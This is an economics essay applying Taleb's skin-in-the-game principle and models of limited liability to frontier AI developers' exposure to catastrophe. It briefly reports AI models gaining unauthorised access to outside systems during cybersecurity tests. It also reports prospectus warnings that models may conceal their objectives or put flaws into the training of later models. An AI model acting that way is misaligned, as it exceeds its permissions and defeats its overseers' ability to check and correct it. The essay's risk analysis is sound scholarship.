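# Skin in the game and AI developers' unequal exposure to catastrophe

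## What skin in the game means

Skin in the game, a phrase common in business and finance, means having a personal stake in how a venture turns out. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, used it to name the principle that people who take risks that may hurt others should bear a real share of the harm themselves. The principle is partly about ethics, since it concerns who may fairly impose a danger on whom, and partly about risk management, since Taleb expects people to build safer houses and run safer banks when a collapse would hurt them too. Much of its appeal comes from the financial crisis of 2008, when bank executives kept the pay they had earned while their banks accumulated hidden risks.

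*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, by Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2014), is the most careful statement of the principle. It proposes that anyone whose action may harm others should have to face some damage from it too. Taleb and Sandis call this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people can follow without working out the probabilities. A token fine would not be enough, because they want the exposure to be large enough to discourage the act. The exposure need not take the same form as the harm. A surgeon has skin in the game if a visible mistake would hurt his reputation, drive away business and lower his future earnings. People also do not always have to use what they make or the service they provide. A barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should take it only if he falls ill.

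### Fragility, and how one person passes it to another

The principle grew out of *Antifragile*, Taleb's 2012 book on things that gain from disorder. In his summary of the book on his website, Fooled by Randomness, Taleb calls a thing fragile if random shocks can do it more harm than good, and antifragile if the reverse holds. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) gives the technical version. It sets a level K below which outcomes count as very bad, and defines ξ as the sum of how bad those outcomes are, each weighted by its probability. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as the spread of outcomes on the bad side increases. That spread is measured by the lower semi-deviation, s⁻, so fragility is written ∂ξ/∂s⁻.

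The same paper proves that fragility of this kind goes together with concavity, which here means that losses grow faster than the shock that causes them. Suppose a 20 per cent fall in house prices costs a bank more than twice as much as a 10 per cent fall. Then a year with no fall followed by a year with a 20 per cent fall hurts the bank more than two years with 10 per cent falls, although the average shock is the same. Taleb concludes that people can measure fragility even where they cannot measure risk. To do so, however, they must know how losses respond to the shock, and outsiders often do not.

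Shifting losses to others creates fragility where there was none. If a bet wins or loses 10 with equal chance, and a trader keeps the winnings while depositors cover the losses, the trader gains 5 on average and the depositors lose 5. If the stake rises to 100, the trader gains 50 on average and the depositors lose 50. The bet as a whole is worth nothing on average in either case, but the trader profits from every increase in its size, and the depositors, who may not know the bet exists, become more fragile each time. In *Having “Skin in the Game”*, his review of the book, the campaigner Ralph Nader quotes Taleb's phrase for this, the "malignant transfer of fragility and antifragility", and notes that a whole division of *Antifragile* already had the title "Skin in the Game".

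Since 2012, Taleb's standing example has been Robert Rubin, who left office as US Treasury Secretary in 1999 and took a senior position at Citigroup. Taleb writes in *Skin in the Game* (2018; Penguin paperback, 2019) that Rubin collected more than $120 million in the decade before the crash and paid nothing back when taxpayers rescued the bank. In what Taleb calls the "Bob Rubin trade", a person draws a steady income from a risk that rarely causes losses, pleads uncertainty when it does, and keeps the income.

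The story is broadly accurate. Gandel (2016), in *Robert Rubin Was Targeted for DOJ Investigation by Financial Crisis Commission*, cites a calculation that Rubin was paid $126 million over nearly ten years. Rubin chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board and reportedly approved the bank's greater risk-taking in the mid-2000s. The official commission on the crisis voted 6–0 to refer him to the Justice Department over statements telling investors that Citigroup had $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, when it had $55 billion. Gandel found no evidence that the department acted. *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Rubin expressed deep regret to the commission, and that its vice chairman attacked him and the former chief executive, Charles Prince, for returning none of their pay.

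Prince testified that Rubin had no responsibility for what happened at the bank, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Citigroup also repaid $20 billion of the $45 billion bailout, and the government turned the rest into shares that it planned to sell, so the bailout was not a $45 billion loss. Taxpayers still bore the risk of losing the money, which is all Taleb's argument requires. We can't tell from this case whether Rubin would have acted differently with his own fortune at stake. He and Prince both said they learned only in the autumn of 2007 how dangerous the mortgage assets were, though the prospect of ruin might have made them look sooner.

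### Hammurabi's builder and the Silver Rule

Taleb and Sandis trace the principle to the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon about 3,800 years ago, and call the law on builders the best risk-management rule ever. In the translation that the Ancient History Sourcebook reprints, if a badly built house collapses and kills its owner, the builder must die. If the collapse kills the owner's son, the builder's son must die. If it kills a slave, the builder owes the owner another slave. He must also pay for ruined goods and rebuild the house at his own expense.

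In Taleb and Sandis's reconstruction, the rule exists because a builder knows more about a house than its buyer or an inspector ever will, and the foundation is the easiest place to hide cost-cutting. A builder who fears a collapse has a reason not to create a defect that an inspector would otherwise have to find.

Their paraphrase leaves out the code's words about bad construction, which make the Babylonian rule closer to a penalty for poor work than to one for every collapse. The clause on the builder's son also fits the principle badly, since the son made none of the decisions. The Assyriologist Claude Johns warns in his introduction in the Ancient History Sourcebook that no evidence survives of how anyone carried out such sentences. The code shows that the idea is old, but nobody knows whether the rule made Babylonian houses sturdier.

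Taleb and Sandis do not want the principle applied literally. They cite the Talmud's discussion of "an eye for an eye". If a blind man puts out someone's eye, a literal reading would let him go free, so the penalty has to be something else, such as money. Converting the penalty into money makes the principle usable where people do different jobs and cannot suffer the same injuries as each other.

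The ethical ancestor of skin in the game is the Silver Rule, which says not to do to others what you would not want them to do to you. Taleb prefers it to the Golden Rule, which says to treat others as you would like to be treated, because the Golden Rule invites meddling. In a talk at Google, *Skin in the Game* (2019), he gave the example that he likes raw Lebanese meat but has no business forcing it on anyone. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, quotes another reason from Taleb's 2018 book, that people know what is bad with much more clarity than what is good. Skin in the game goes further than the Silver Rule because it makes a builder live in the house he builds, rather than just imagine living there.

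By 2018 Taleb had made the principle stricter. The Penguin edition says that "those who don't take risks should never be involved in making decisions", a much stronger demand than that anyone who may harm others should have some exposure to the harm. The Economist's review *Black swan down* (2018) applied this demand to Taleb himself. It objected that he condemns Western intervention in Libya with no stake of his own there, while the people of Benghazi might have died had NATO stayed away. The objection also applies to the principle itself, because refusing to act can harm others too, and the principle as Taleb and Sandis state it covers only those involved in an action.

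### An incentive and a filter

Exposure can reduce harm in two ways. It gives people who can be hurt an incentive to take care, and it acts as a filter by ruining bad risk-takers, which stops them from harming anyone again. Taleb and Sandis complain that economists have studied the incentive and neglected the filter. A reckless driver is in the crash along with his victims, and eventually a crash ends his driving. An unskilled forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt, but one who only sells forecasts can carry on for decades. Ruin is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, a condition that nobody leaves after entering it, and without skin in the game only the victims enter it.

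In the 2018 book, Taleb calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence". He doubts that people learn much from their own or others' mistakes. He says flying became safer partly because bad pilots died in their own crashes.

Exposure works as an incentive only if a person foresees the loss and believes it could happen to him, but it can work before anyone suffers. As a filter, it works without foresight, so it catches sincere fools as well as cynics. Taleb and Sandis say in a footnote that exposure stops the crooks in the short term and removes the fools in the long term. But the filter works only after something has gone wrong, and it requires repeated failures, each small enough that other people survive it. It therefore can't protect anyone from extinction, which would leave no survivors.

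Taleb has offered mostly anecdotes as evidence for the incentive. In *Skin in the Game* (2013), presented at Stanford, he repeated a reader's story that Brazil had found it could cut helicopter crashes by making engineers take a half-hour flight once a month, at random. He gave no figures.

### Four terms from economics

Skin in the game overlaps with older concepts such as the agency problem, the conflict that arises when one person decides and others bear the results, as when a manager runs a company for its shareholders. The usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to performance. Taleb and Sandis object that performance reveals little about risk when the worst outcomes are rare, because a prudent manager and one who took hidden risks but got lucky can have the same ten good years, and a bonus then rewards the hidden risks. Skin in the game is a proposed cure for such problems. It also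 covers people who never hired the decision-maker, such as the taxpayers who backed Citigroup.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver who stops locking the car because it is fully insured is a mild example. Someone without skin in the game doesn't necessarily show moral hazard, because he might have taken the same foolish risk with his own money. Taleb and Sandis would still want him exposed to the loss, because it would put him out of business.

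An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction, like smoke from a factory. Economists since Arthur Pigou have proposed taxing the factory for the amount of damage it causes. Taleb and Sandis note that such a tax fails when nobody can easily identify who caused the harm. A company can also pay the tax out of revenue while the manager who chose the dirty process loses nothing, whereas skin in the game requires the person who decides to be exposed to the loss.

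Tail risk is the risk of a rare outcome far worse than the usual ones, whoever suffers it. A solo climber, for example, takes a tail risk and has full skin in the game. Taleb and Sandis focus on tails because in what they call fat-tailed domains, the largest single observation can be of the same order as the sum of all of them. An observer therefore learns very little about the total from a long record without an extreme event. They warn that small errors in a model can turn a supposed one-in-a-million chance of disaster into one in 50. If outsiders cannot estimate the tail, they cannot set the right tax or bonus either. The remaining option is to ensure that the person deciding would share in the disaster, since, as Taleb and Sandis write, "the agent knows which tail events do not affect him".

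### Why equity is not the same thing

Stock options give executives a share of the gains from a risk but not the losses, although companies often say that executives have skin in the game because they own equity. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive holds options to buy 10,000 of them at that price. She can choose a safe plan that lifts the shares to $105, or a gamble that sends them to $140 or $40 with equal chance. The safe plan makes her options worth $50,000. The gamble makes them worth either $400,000 or nothing, which averages $200,000, so she does better on average by gambling. An investor with 10,000 shares would gain $50,000 from the safe plan and lose $100,000 on average from the gamble.

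Taleb and Sandis call this optionality, which means having more to gain than to lose from chance, and so benefiting when outcomes become more spread out. They estimate that American managers received more than $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while investors lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash or Treasury bills. The comparison is crude because it does not match managers' pay to their own companies' losses, but it shows that managers as a group could do well while owners did badly.

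If the executive replaced her options with shares bought from her own savings, she would lose when the company loses, which would solve part of the problem. But if the failed gamble also poisoned a town and the townspeople were never compensated, neither options nor shares would expose her to that harm. Taleb praises hedge-fund owners who keep at least half of their net worth in their own funds. This aligns their interests with their clients' but does not expose them to the harm a fund's collapse might do to strangers. Eliason's *Skin in the Game*, a collection of highlights from Taleb's book, includes a passage in which Taleb argues that many start-up founders lack true skin in the game because they aim to sell the company or take it public.

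### Necessary, perhaps not sufficient

Admirers of the principle tend to leave out two qualifications in the 2014 paper. The paper calls the rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient". One reason is that exposure makes people careful only about dangers they believe in. Overconfident chief executives, according to a footnote, put too much of their own wealth into their companies and end up taking more risk.

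The other qualification concerns systemic risks, those that threaten a whole system such as banking. It builds on Taleb and Sandis's discussion of moral luck, where they argue that if an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in tragedy, nobody may justify performing it thousands of times because each act is nearly safe. (A thousand independent repetitions carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one tragedy.) The greater the possible disaster, the smaller the probability needed to make the act wrong. For systemic risks the rule becomes "far more rigid", and "some decisions should never be taken by a certain class of people."

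The paper doesn't specify which decisions or which class it means. On one reading, people without skin in the game must keep out of such decisions. On another, some harms are so large that no one's exposure could match them, so nobody should be allowed to take the risk, however much they have staked. A remark elsewhere in the paper suggests a third possibility, that where nobody can enforce skin in the game, the system should be changed so that errors do less damage.

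Taleb and Sandis also think of their rule as a voluntary bargain, such as "I buy your goods if you use them", that doesn't need the state. Penguin Random House's summary of the 2018 book goes further and claims that skin in the game corrects the asymmetry "better than thousands of laws and regulations". But a stranger who lives downstream can't strike such a bargain as a customer can, so protecting him requires a law that imposes the exposure on whoever creates the risk.

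### The argument about frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, look like a natural case for the principle. A handful of them decide how fast to build and what to release. Success enriches their founders, staff and investors, while a catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control, would fall mostly on people who had no say. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen, and a developer knows more about its own models than an inspector does, much as the Babylonian builder knew more about his foundations. A resemblance is not yet an argument, though. To justify making developers bear more of the possible harm, four premises have to hold:

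1. Frontier developers and the people behind them capture the gains from building more capable AI, or a large part of them.
2. Their losses are capped: in a catastrophe they would lose far less than the harm done to everyone else.
3. The cap makes them take more risk than they otherwise would. A company might run the same risk out of optimism or fear of its rivals, and then this premise is false even if the cap is real.
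4. Exposing them to more of the harm would reduce the risk. This could fail even if the other premises are true, for instance if the penalty came too late or if the people deciding did not believe in the danger.

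## How sharing gains but not losses rewards hidden risk

Whether a cap on losses makes people take more risk is partly a matter of arithmetic, which Taleb and Sandis work through in a short model. An agent takes risks with a principal's money, and the principal bears the losses, as with a fund manager and her investors. The agent receives a fixed share of each period's gain and pays nothing towards a loss. Her only penalty is losing her job after the first loss.

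### The agent's expected pay

The model needs only a few symbols:

- γ (gamma) is the agent's share of a gain, between 0 and 1.
- F⁺ is the probability that a period ends in a gain. The probability of a loss, F⁻, is therefore 1 − F⁺.
- E⁺ is the average gain in periods that end in a gain, and E⁻ is the average result, a negative number, in periods that end in a loss.

Taleb and Sandis also include a hurdle, a minimum return the agent must beat before she earns anything, but setting it at zero changes nothing important. They assume the odds are the same in every period, regardless of earlier outcomes.

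To earn anything in the first period the agent needs one gain, which has probability F⁺. To earn in the second she needs two gains in a row, with probability (F⁺)², and to earn in the tenth she needs ten in a row, with probability (F⁺)¹⁰. The number of paydays she can expect is the sum F⁺ + (F⁺)² + (F⁺)³ and so on, which comes to F⁺/(1 − F⁺) if she may carry on indefinitely. Each payday is worth γ · E⁺ on average, so:

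**Expected pay ≈ γ · E⁺ · F⁺/(1 − F⁺)**

With a limit of M periods the sum is slightly smaller, F⁺(1 − (F⁺)ᴹ)/(1 − F⁺), which is why the formula is approximate.

The average loss, E⁻, does not appear in the formula. The activity's true worth per period is m = F⁺E⁺ + F⁻E⁻, but the agent's pay depends only on F⁺ and E⁺. She cares how likely a loss is, because she would lose her job, but not how large it is. Any change that makes losses rarer therefore benefits her, even if it makes them so much bigger that m turns negative. Statisticians call a pattern of frequent small gains and rare huge losses negatively skewed, and an agent paid this way does best with the most negatively skewed activity she can find.

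### Two projects

Suppose the agent keeps a fifth of each gain (γ = 0.2) and can choose between two projects.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10, with probability 0.7 | 10, with probability 0.99 |
| Loss | 5, with probability 0.3 | 2,000, with probability 0.01 |
| Worth per period | +5.5 | −10.1 |
| Agent's expected total pay | 4.7 | 198 |
| Principal's expected total, after paying the agent | +13.7 | −1,208 |

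The agent's expected pay from A is 0.2 × 10 × 0.7/0.3, or 4.7. From B it is 0.2 × 10 × 0.99/0.01, or 198. She therefore expects 42 times as much from the project that ruins her principal. If the possible loss in B were 2 million instead of 2,000, her expected pay would still be 198.

Most of that gap comes from the threat of dismissal, which is supposed to keep her careful. In a single period she expects 1.4 from A and 1.98 from B, a modest difference. But A will probably get her fired within a few periods, while B lets her keep the job for 100 periods on average. Firing people at the first loss therefore punishes strategies with frequent small losses far more than strategies with rare enormous ones.

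Charging the agent more than about 193 when B fails would make A the better option for her, because that is how much more she stands to gain from B. That amount is less than a tenth of the loss, which fits Taleb and Sandis's view that exposure has to discourage the act but need not match the harm. The charge must grow as the disaster becomes rarer. If B failed once in 1,000 periods instead of once in 100, the agent would expect to earn 1,998 from B, and the charge would have to be about ten times as large. She would also have to be able to pay it if the loss came in the first period, before she had earned anything.

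The principal can't easily tell which project he is paying for, because B has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 periods without a loss. Real distributions can be even more misleading. Taleb and Sandis describe a fat-tailed, negatively skewed distribution in which more than 90 per cent of results are better than the true mean.

This can cause trouble even when every agent is honest and believes in what they do. If 100 agents run A and 100 run B, about three of those running A and 90 of those running B will still have a spotless record after ten periods. An investor who backs agents with spotless records will mostly back those running B.

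### When the stake grows with each success

So far the agent has risked the same amount every time. Successful people usually attract more money, though, and Taleb and Sandis add this by letting the stake grow at a rate r for as long as she avoids a loss. In period i the stake is eʳⁱ, where e is about 2.718, so a rate of 0.3 means growth of about 35 per cent a period. In place of F⁺/(1 − F⁺) they calculate a multiplier, the number by which to multiply γ · E⁺ to get her expected pay. Their values, which fit a horizon of 20 periods, are:

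| Probability of a gain, F⁺ | No growth | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.57 | 4.93 | 11.09 |
| 0.7 | 2.32 | 4.8 | 12.05 | 38.15 |
| 0.8 | 3.72 | 10.07 | 34.55 | 147.57 |
| 0.9 | 5.47 | 19.59 | 86.53 | 445.59 |

The fastest growth raises the multiplier about sevenfold for an agent who loses in four periods out of ten, and about 81-fold, from 5.47 to 445.59, for one who loses in one period out of ten. The two advantages multiply because rarer losses give the stake more time to grow, and growth makes each extra period worth more.

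Taleb and Sandis's conclusion holds, but they overstate the size of the effect. Their calculation values every gain in a run at the stake reached when the run ends, as if a manager's first bonus depended on the size of her fund ten years later. It also leaves out agents who survive all 20 periods, which makes the multiplier without growth too low. If each gain is valued at the stake of its own period and the survivors are included, growth raises the multiplier at F⁺ = 0.9 from 7.9 to about 272, a 34-fold increase. At F⁺ = 0.6, the increase is not quite threefold.

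When F⁺ = 0.9 and the stake grows by more than about 11 per cent a period, each period has a higher expected value for the agent than the one before, even though she is less likely to reach it. The principal's potential loss grows with the stake. At a growth rate of 0.3, both are 20 times their initial size after ten successes. Taleb and Sandis illustrate this with IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in the subprime crisis. Its risk kept growing as long as no losses appeared.

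Hedge funds commonly charge about 20 per cent of gains. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, describes research by Ben-David, Birru and Rossi which found that investors effectively paid about 50 per cent. One fund's losses do not reduce the fee an investor owes to another, and managers often close funds, or investors withdraw, after a bad period. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees and still collected $4.4 billion in incentive fees. These figures show that fees treat gains and losses differently in practice, but not how many managers took hidden risks as a result.

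Economists disagree about whether a better contract could solve the problem. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, show that managers can exploit performance pay even if the employer delays it and can take it back, unless outsiders can see the managers' positions and strategies. Young (2013) concludes that it is virtually impossible to write a performance contract that solves the problem of hidden tail risk. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful. In their model, managers take hidden tail risks mainly when they are impatient and can apply their skill to much larger sums. A long-term contract that adjusts the date of payment according to past results can deter them. Taleb and Sandis's claim that nothing can replace skin in the game under these conditions is therefore stronger than the economics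 supports.

### Do AI companies fit the model?

Successful AI companies have attracted a lot of money. Quartz (2026) puts the value of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $380 billion in February 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, partly to buy more computing power. It went public in November and ended its first trading day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), more than four times its value in February.

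In the model, a single stake multiplies both the gains and the losses, but investors in AI are paying for revenue, and a company's valuation doesn't measure how much harm it could do. Investment can still increase the danger because it funds the training of more powerful AI systems, which can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them. The model overstates the danger from growth if the possible harm grows more slowly than the company's value, and understates it if the harm grows faster.

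People at AI companies also bear some losses. Founders and employees who own shares lose money when the shares fall, and Taleb and Sandis count a damaged reputation as exposure too. Such losses weaken the incentive to take hidden risks but may not reverse it. An agent who would lose 50 when project B fails still expects a net 148 from it, compared with less than 5 from A. The strength of the remaining incentive depends on how much of a very large loss would reach the people deciding, which depends on their holdings and on the law.

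The rule that the first loss ends the job is too strict for AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. The share sale went ahead less than four weeks later. If only a far more serious failure would stop a developer, it can keep profiting for longer than its record of incidents would suggest.

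The assumption of identical, independent periods fits AI worst. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Mills notes, that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that people may be unable to keep up with the models' work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) cites a further warning that misaligned models (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could introduce flaws into the training of later ones. The chance of disaster might then rise with each success. Suppose the probability of a loss in project B starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point each period. The agent's expected pay falls from 198 to about 22, which is still almost five times what she would get from A. Better safety research could instead lower the chance of disaster over time, in which case the formula understates her pay. In both cases, a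 long safe record with weaker models is weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

### When the risk is not hidden

Some AI developers speak openly about catastrophic risks, unlike the people Taleb and Sandis describe, who hide risks where nobody will look. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must list risks in a prospectus, but nobody required Amodei to write the long essay described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in which he warned of civilisation-scale damage. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs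 IPO push*.

Disclosure would end the problem in Taleb and Sandis's model, because a principal who learned that B loses 10.1 a period would refuse to pay for it. But in their model the principal bears the whole loss. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall mostly on people who are neither agents nor investors. Suppose investors receive the remaining four-fifths of each gain but can lose no more than 100 when B fails, since shareholders' losses are capped, and strangers bear the other 1,900. Each period of B is then worth:

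- 1.98 to the agent, who receives 0.2 × 10 with probability 0.99.
- 6.92 to the investors, who receive 8 with probability 0.99 and lose 100 with probability 0.01.
- −19 to the strangers, who lose 1,900 with probability 0.01.

The investors would expect only 4.1 a period from A. They prefer B even when they know every number in the table, so the agent has no reason to hide anything from them.

The size of the loss therefore doesn't affect the decision, whether or not the risk is public, provided that neither the agent nor the investors would bear most of it. The effect of a growing stake holds under the same condition. Taleb and Sandis's account of deception, however, doesn't apply when the risk is public. If investors already know about the danger, a good record has not fooled them, and the transparency that Foster and Young recommend won't make them withdraw. Nor is the developer necessarily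 acting in bad faith. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, also describes a "classic moral hazard" that doesn't depend on concealment. It arises because harms fall on users and the wider community while competition discourages developers from taking precautions. This is an economic argument from the study's discussion, not something the experts voted on.

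Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent above their offer price on the first day of trading, after the warnings had appeared. The rise doesn't show whether investors expected others to bear the harm, thought the warnings exaggerated, or trusted Anthropic to prevent the disaster. Disclosure may still help the strangers in the example, who have no shares to sell but can ask legislators to act once the danger is public.

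A risk can also remain partly hidden after a company announces it, because outsiders may know that catastrophe is possible without knowing how probable it is or which precautions the company skipped. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses catastrophe bonds, investments whose holders lose money if a specified disaster happens, and finds that they are of limited use for AI because frontier developers know much more than the rest of the market. The developers may not know the odds themselves. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. That would narrow the gap in knowledge between developers and inspectors, but only because developers would know less too.

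### A known danger that everyone shares

Competition can make the size of a catastrophe irrelevant to the decision to deploy AI, even if the people deciding would suffer all of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual work that people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer a catastrophe of size D. When the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same either way, so deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π.

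If the cost is 10, the catastrophe 1,000 and the probability of safety 0.9, each rival will want to deploy first once the prize exceeds about 11, but the winner expects a net gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds about 122. In the range between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both rivals race towards a result they expect to be bad for themselves. A larger catastrophe widens the region.

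This result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as safely. If holding back made the catastrophe less likely, D would no longer cancel, and a larger D would give the developer more reason to hold back. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals who can still choose whether to start racing may both hold back if the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. But developers who believe they are more cautious than their rival have more reason to deploy. If a developer's leaders think their system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and their rival's only 0.85, they will think deploying first averts an expected loss of 50, which is more than the cost of 10. They would then deploy even for no prize, and the worse they thought the catastrophe would be, the more reason they would have to go first.

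## How company law, insolvency and legal exemptions cap a developer's losses

The investors who preferred project B could lose at most 100 when it failed, and strangers bore the other 1,900. Company law caps real investors' losses in a similar way through limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company with $1 trillion of assets does $10 trillion of harm, its victims can claim the assets, but they can't claim the remaining $9 trillion from the shareholders.

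### Why limited liability exists

Large companies need money from many people who don't know one another and can't watch the managers closely. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985) how capping shareholders' losses helps companies pool that money. Without a cap, creditors would pursue the richest shareholders first, so a rich investor would have to track the others' wealth. The cap also makes shares easy to trade, because a share exposes a pensioner and a billionaire to the same maximum loss and both can buy it at the same price. And people can put small sums into hundreds of companies without fearing that a single company will cost them everything they own.

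These reasons are most convincing where the creditor chose to deal with the company. A bank knows about the cap before it lends, so it can charge more interest or demand collateral. A stranger whom the company harms has no chance to set terms beforehand. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman therefore proposed ending the cap for torts, the wrongs other than breach of contract that a victim can sue over.

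Under their proposal, each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to his holding. In the example above, a fund with 1 per cent of the company would lose its $10 billion investment and owe another $90 billion. A saver with $1,000 of shares would lose that and owe another $9,000. Nobody would have to cover anyone else's share, so investors would have no reason to check one another's wealth. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that companies could still pool capital and list their shares. The price of a dangerous company's shares would fall to reflect the harm it might do, which would give its managers a reason to reduce the danger. To stop investors from escaping the debt by selling as bad news came out, it would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came first.

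Critics doubted that anyone could collect the money from shareholders. Joseph Grundfest replied in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts can't reach or who have little to lose, while everyone else would get similar returns through other financial contracts. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992) that an American state court would often lack power over shareholders who lived in other states.

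In California, shareholders were liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931. Mark Weinstein (2003) found no sign that share prices changed when the state switched to limited liability. Proportional liability therefore doesn't seem to have deterred investors, contrary to what its opponents would expect. But prices might also have stayed the same because investors never expected creditors to collect much from them, and in that case the rule did little to make companies careful.

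### A share as an option on the company

Limited liability gives even ordinary shares some of the character of a stock option. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes noticed this in 1973, and Robert Merton developed it in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). Suppose a company has assets worth V and must repay a debt of D. If V is larger, the shareholders pay the debt and keep the rest. If V is smaller, they walk away and leave the company to its lenders. The shares therefore pay:

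**max(V − D, 0)**

Shares in an indebted company pay the same as a call option (the right to buy at a fixed price) on its assets, with the debt as the fixed price. Like an executive's stock options, they gain value when volatility rises. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and a debt of 80 due in a year. If the value of the assets typically moves by 20 per cent a year, the option formula values the shares at about 21, ignoring interest. If it typically moves by 60 per cent, the shares are worth about 33. The assets are worth 100 in both cases, so the increase comes from the lenders.

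Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how this affects the choices of managers who run a company for its owners. Suppose the managers of the same company can leave the assets at 100 or take a gamble that is equally likely to turn them into 130 or 40. The gamble loses 15 on average. But the shareholders would get 20 if the assets were left alone and an average of 25 from the gamble, because they receive 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The lenders would get an average of 60 from the gamble instead of 80.

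Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders anticipate this. They charge more interest or write conditions into the loan, so the owners pay for their own temptation. Potential accident victims can do neither. Even a company with no bank debt holds an option against them, with the damages it might owe in place of D.

That option is worth more the closer the damages could come to the company's assets. If a company has assets of 100 and could owe at most 5, its shareholders bear almost every loss it causes and gain almost nothing from extra volatility. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, shareholders would bear the full cost of a $1 billion lawsuit, and the cap would help them only if the harm were on the scale of the company's value.

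### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out what the cap does to a company's spending on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. The unpayable part of the damages gives it no reason to be careful. The model has four quantities:

- x is the amount the company spends on precautions.
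- p(x) is the probability of a disaster, which falls as x rises.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens.
- W is the value of the company's assets.

The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x)·L, where x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and L is the size of the loss. A company that must pay for all the harm it does, but can't pay more than its assets W, minimises roughly x + p(x)·min(L, W), where min(L, W) is the smaller of L and W.

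Suppose the probability of disaster is p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/10), where x is the company's spending on precautions in billions of dollars. Without any precautions, the probability is 1 per cent, and each $10 billion spent cuts the remaining probability by about 63 per cent. The company has assets of $1 trillion, and the disaster would cost $10 trillion.

The first $1 billion of precautions lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.905 per cent. This reduces society's expected loss by $9.5 billion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss falls by only $0.95 billion, less than the precautions cost. Each further billion saves even less, so the company spends nothing. Society would want it to keep spending until an extra billion saved only a billion. That happens at about $23 billion, when the probability has fallen to 0.1 per cent. Spending that much would lower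 society's expected loss from $100 billion to $10 billion, but the company's only from $10 billion to $1 billion.

If the disaster killed all 8.2 billion people alive, and each life were valued at $10 million, in line with the figures American regulators use, the loss would be $82,000 trillion. That is more than a hundred times all the private wealth in the world, so even unlimited shareholder liability would cover less than 1% of it. For society, it would be worth spending about $113 billion on precautions, which would reduce the probability of the disaster to about one in 8 million. The company would still spend nothing, because it would still have only $1 trillion to lose.

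| Loss from the disaster | Precautions society wants | A company worth $1 trillion chooses | A company worth $1.75 trillion chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | none | none | none |
| $1.5 trillion | $4.1 billion | none | $4.1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $23 billion | none | $5.6 billion |
| $82,000 trillion | $113 billion | none | $5.6 billion |

The cap makes no difference to losses smaller than the company's assets. A company worth $1.75 trillion that might do $1.5 trillion of harm chooses the same precautions society would want. If the possible harm is only $0.5 trillion, neither the company nor society wants any precautions, because in this example they cost more than they save.

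### What the assumptions drive

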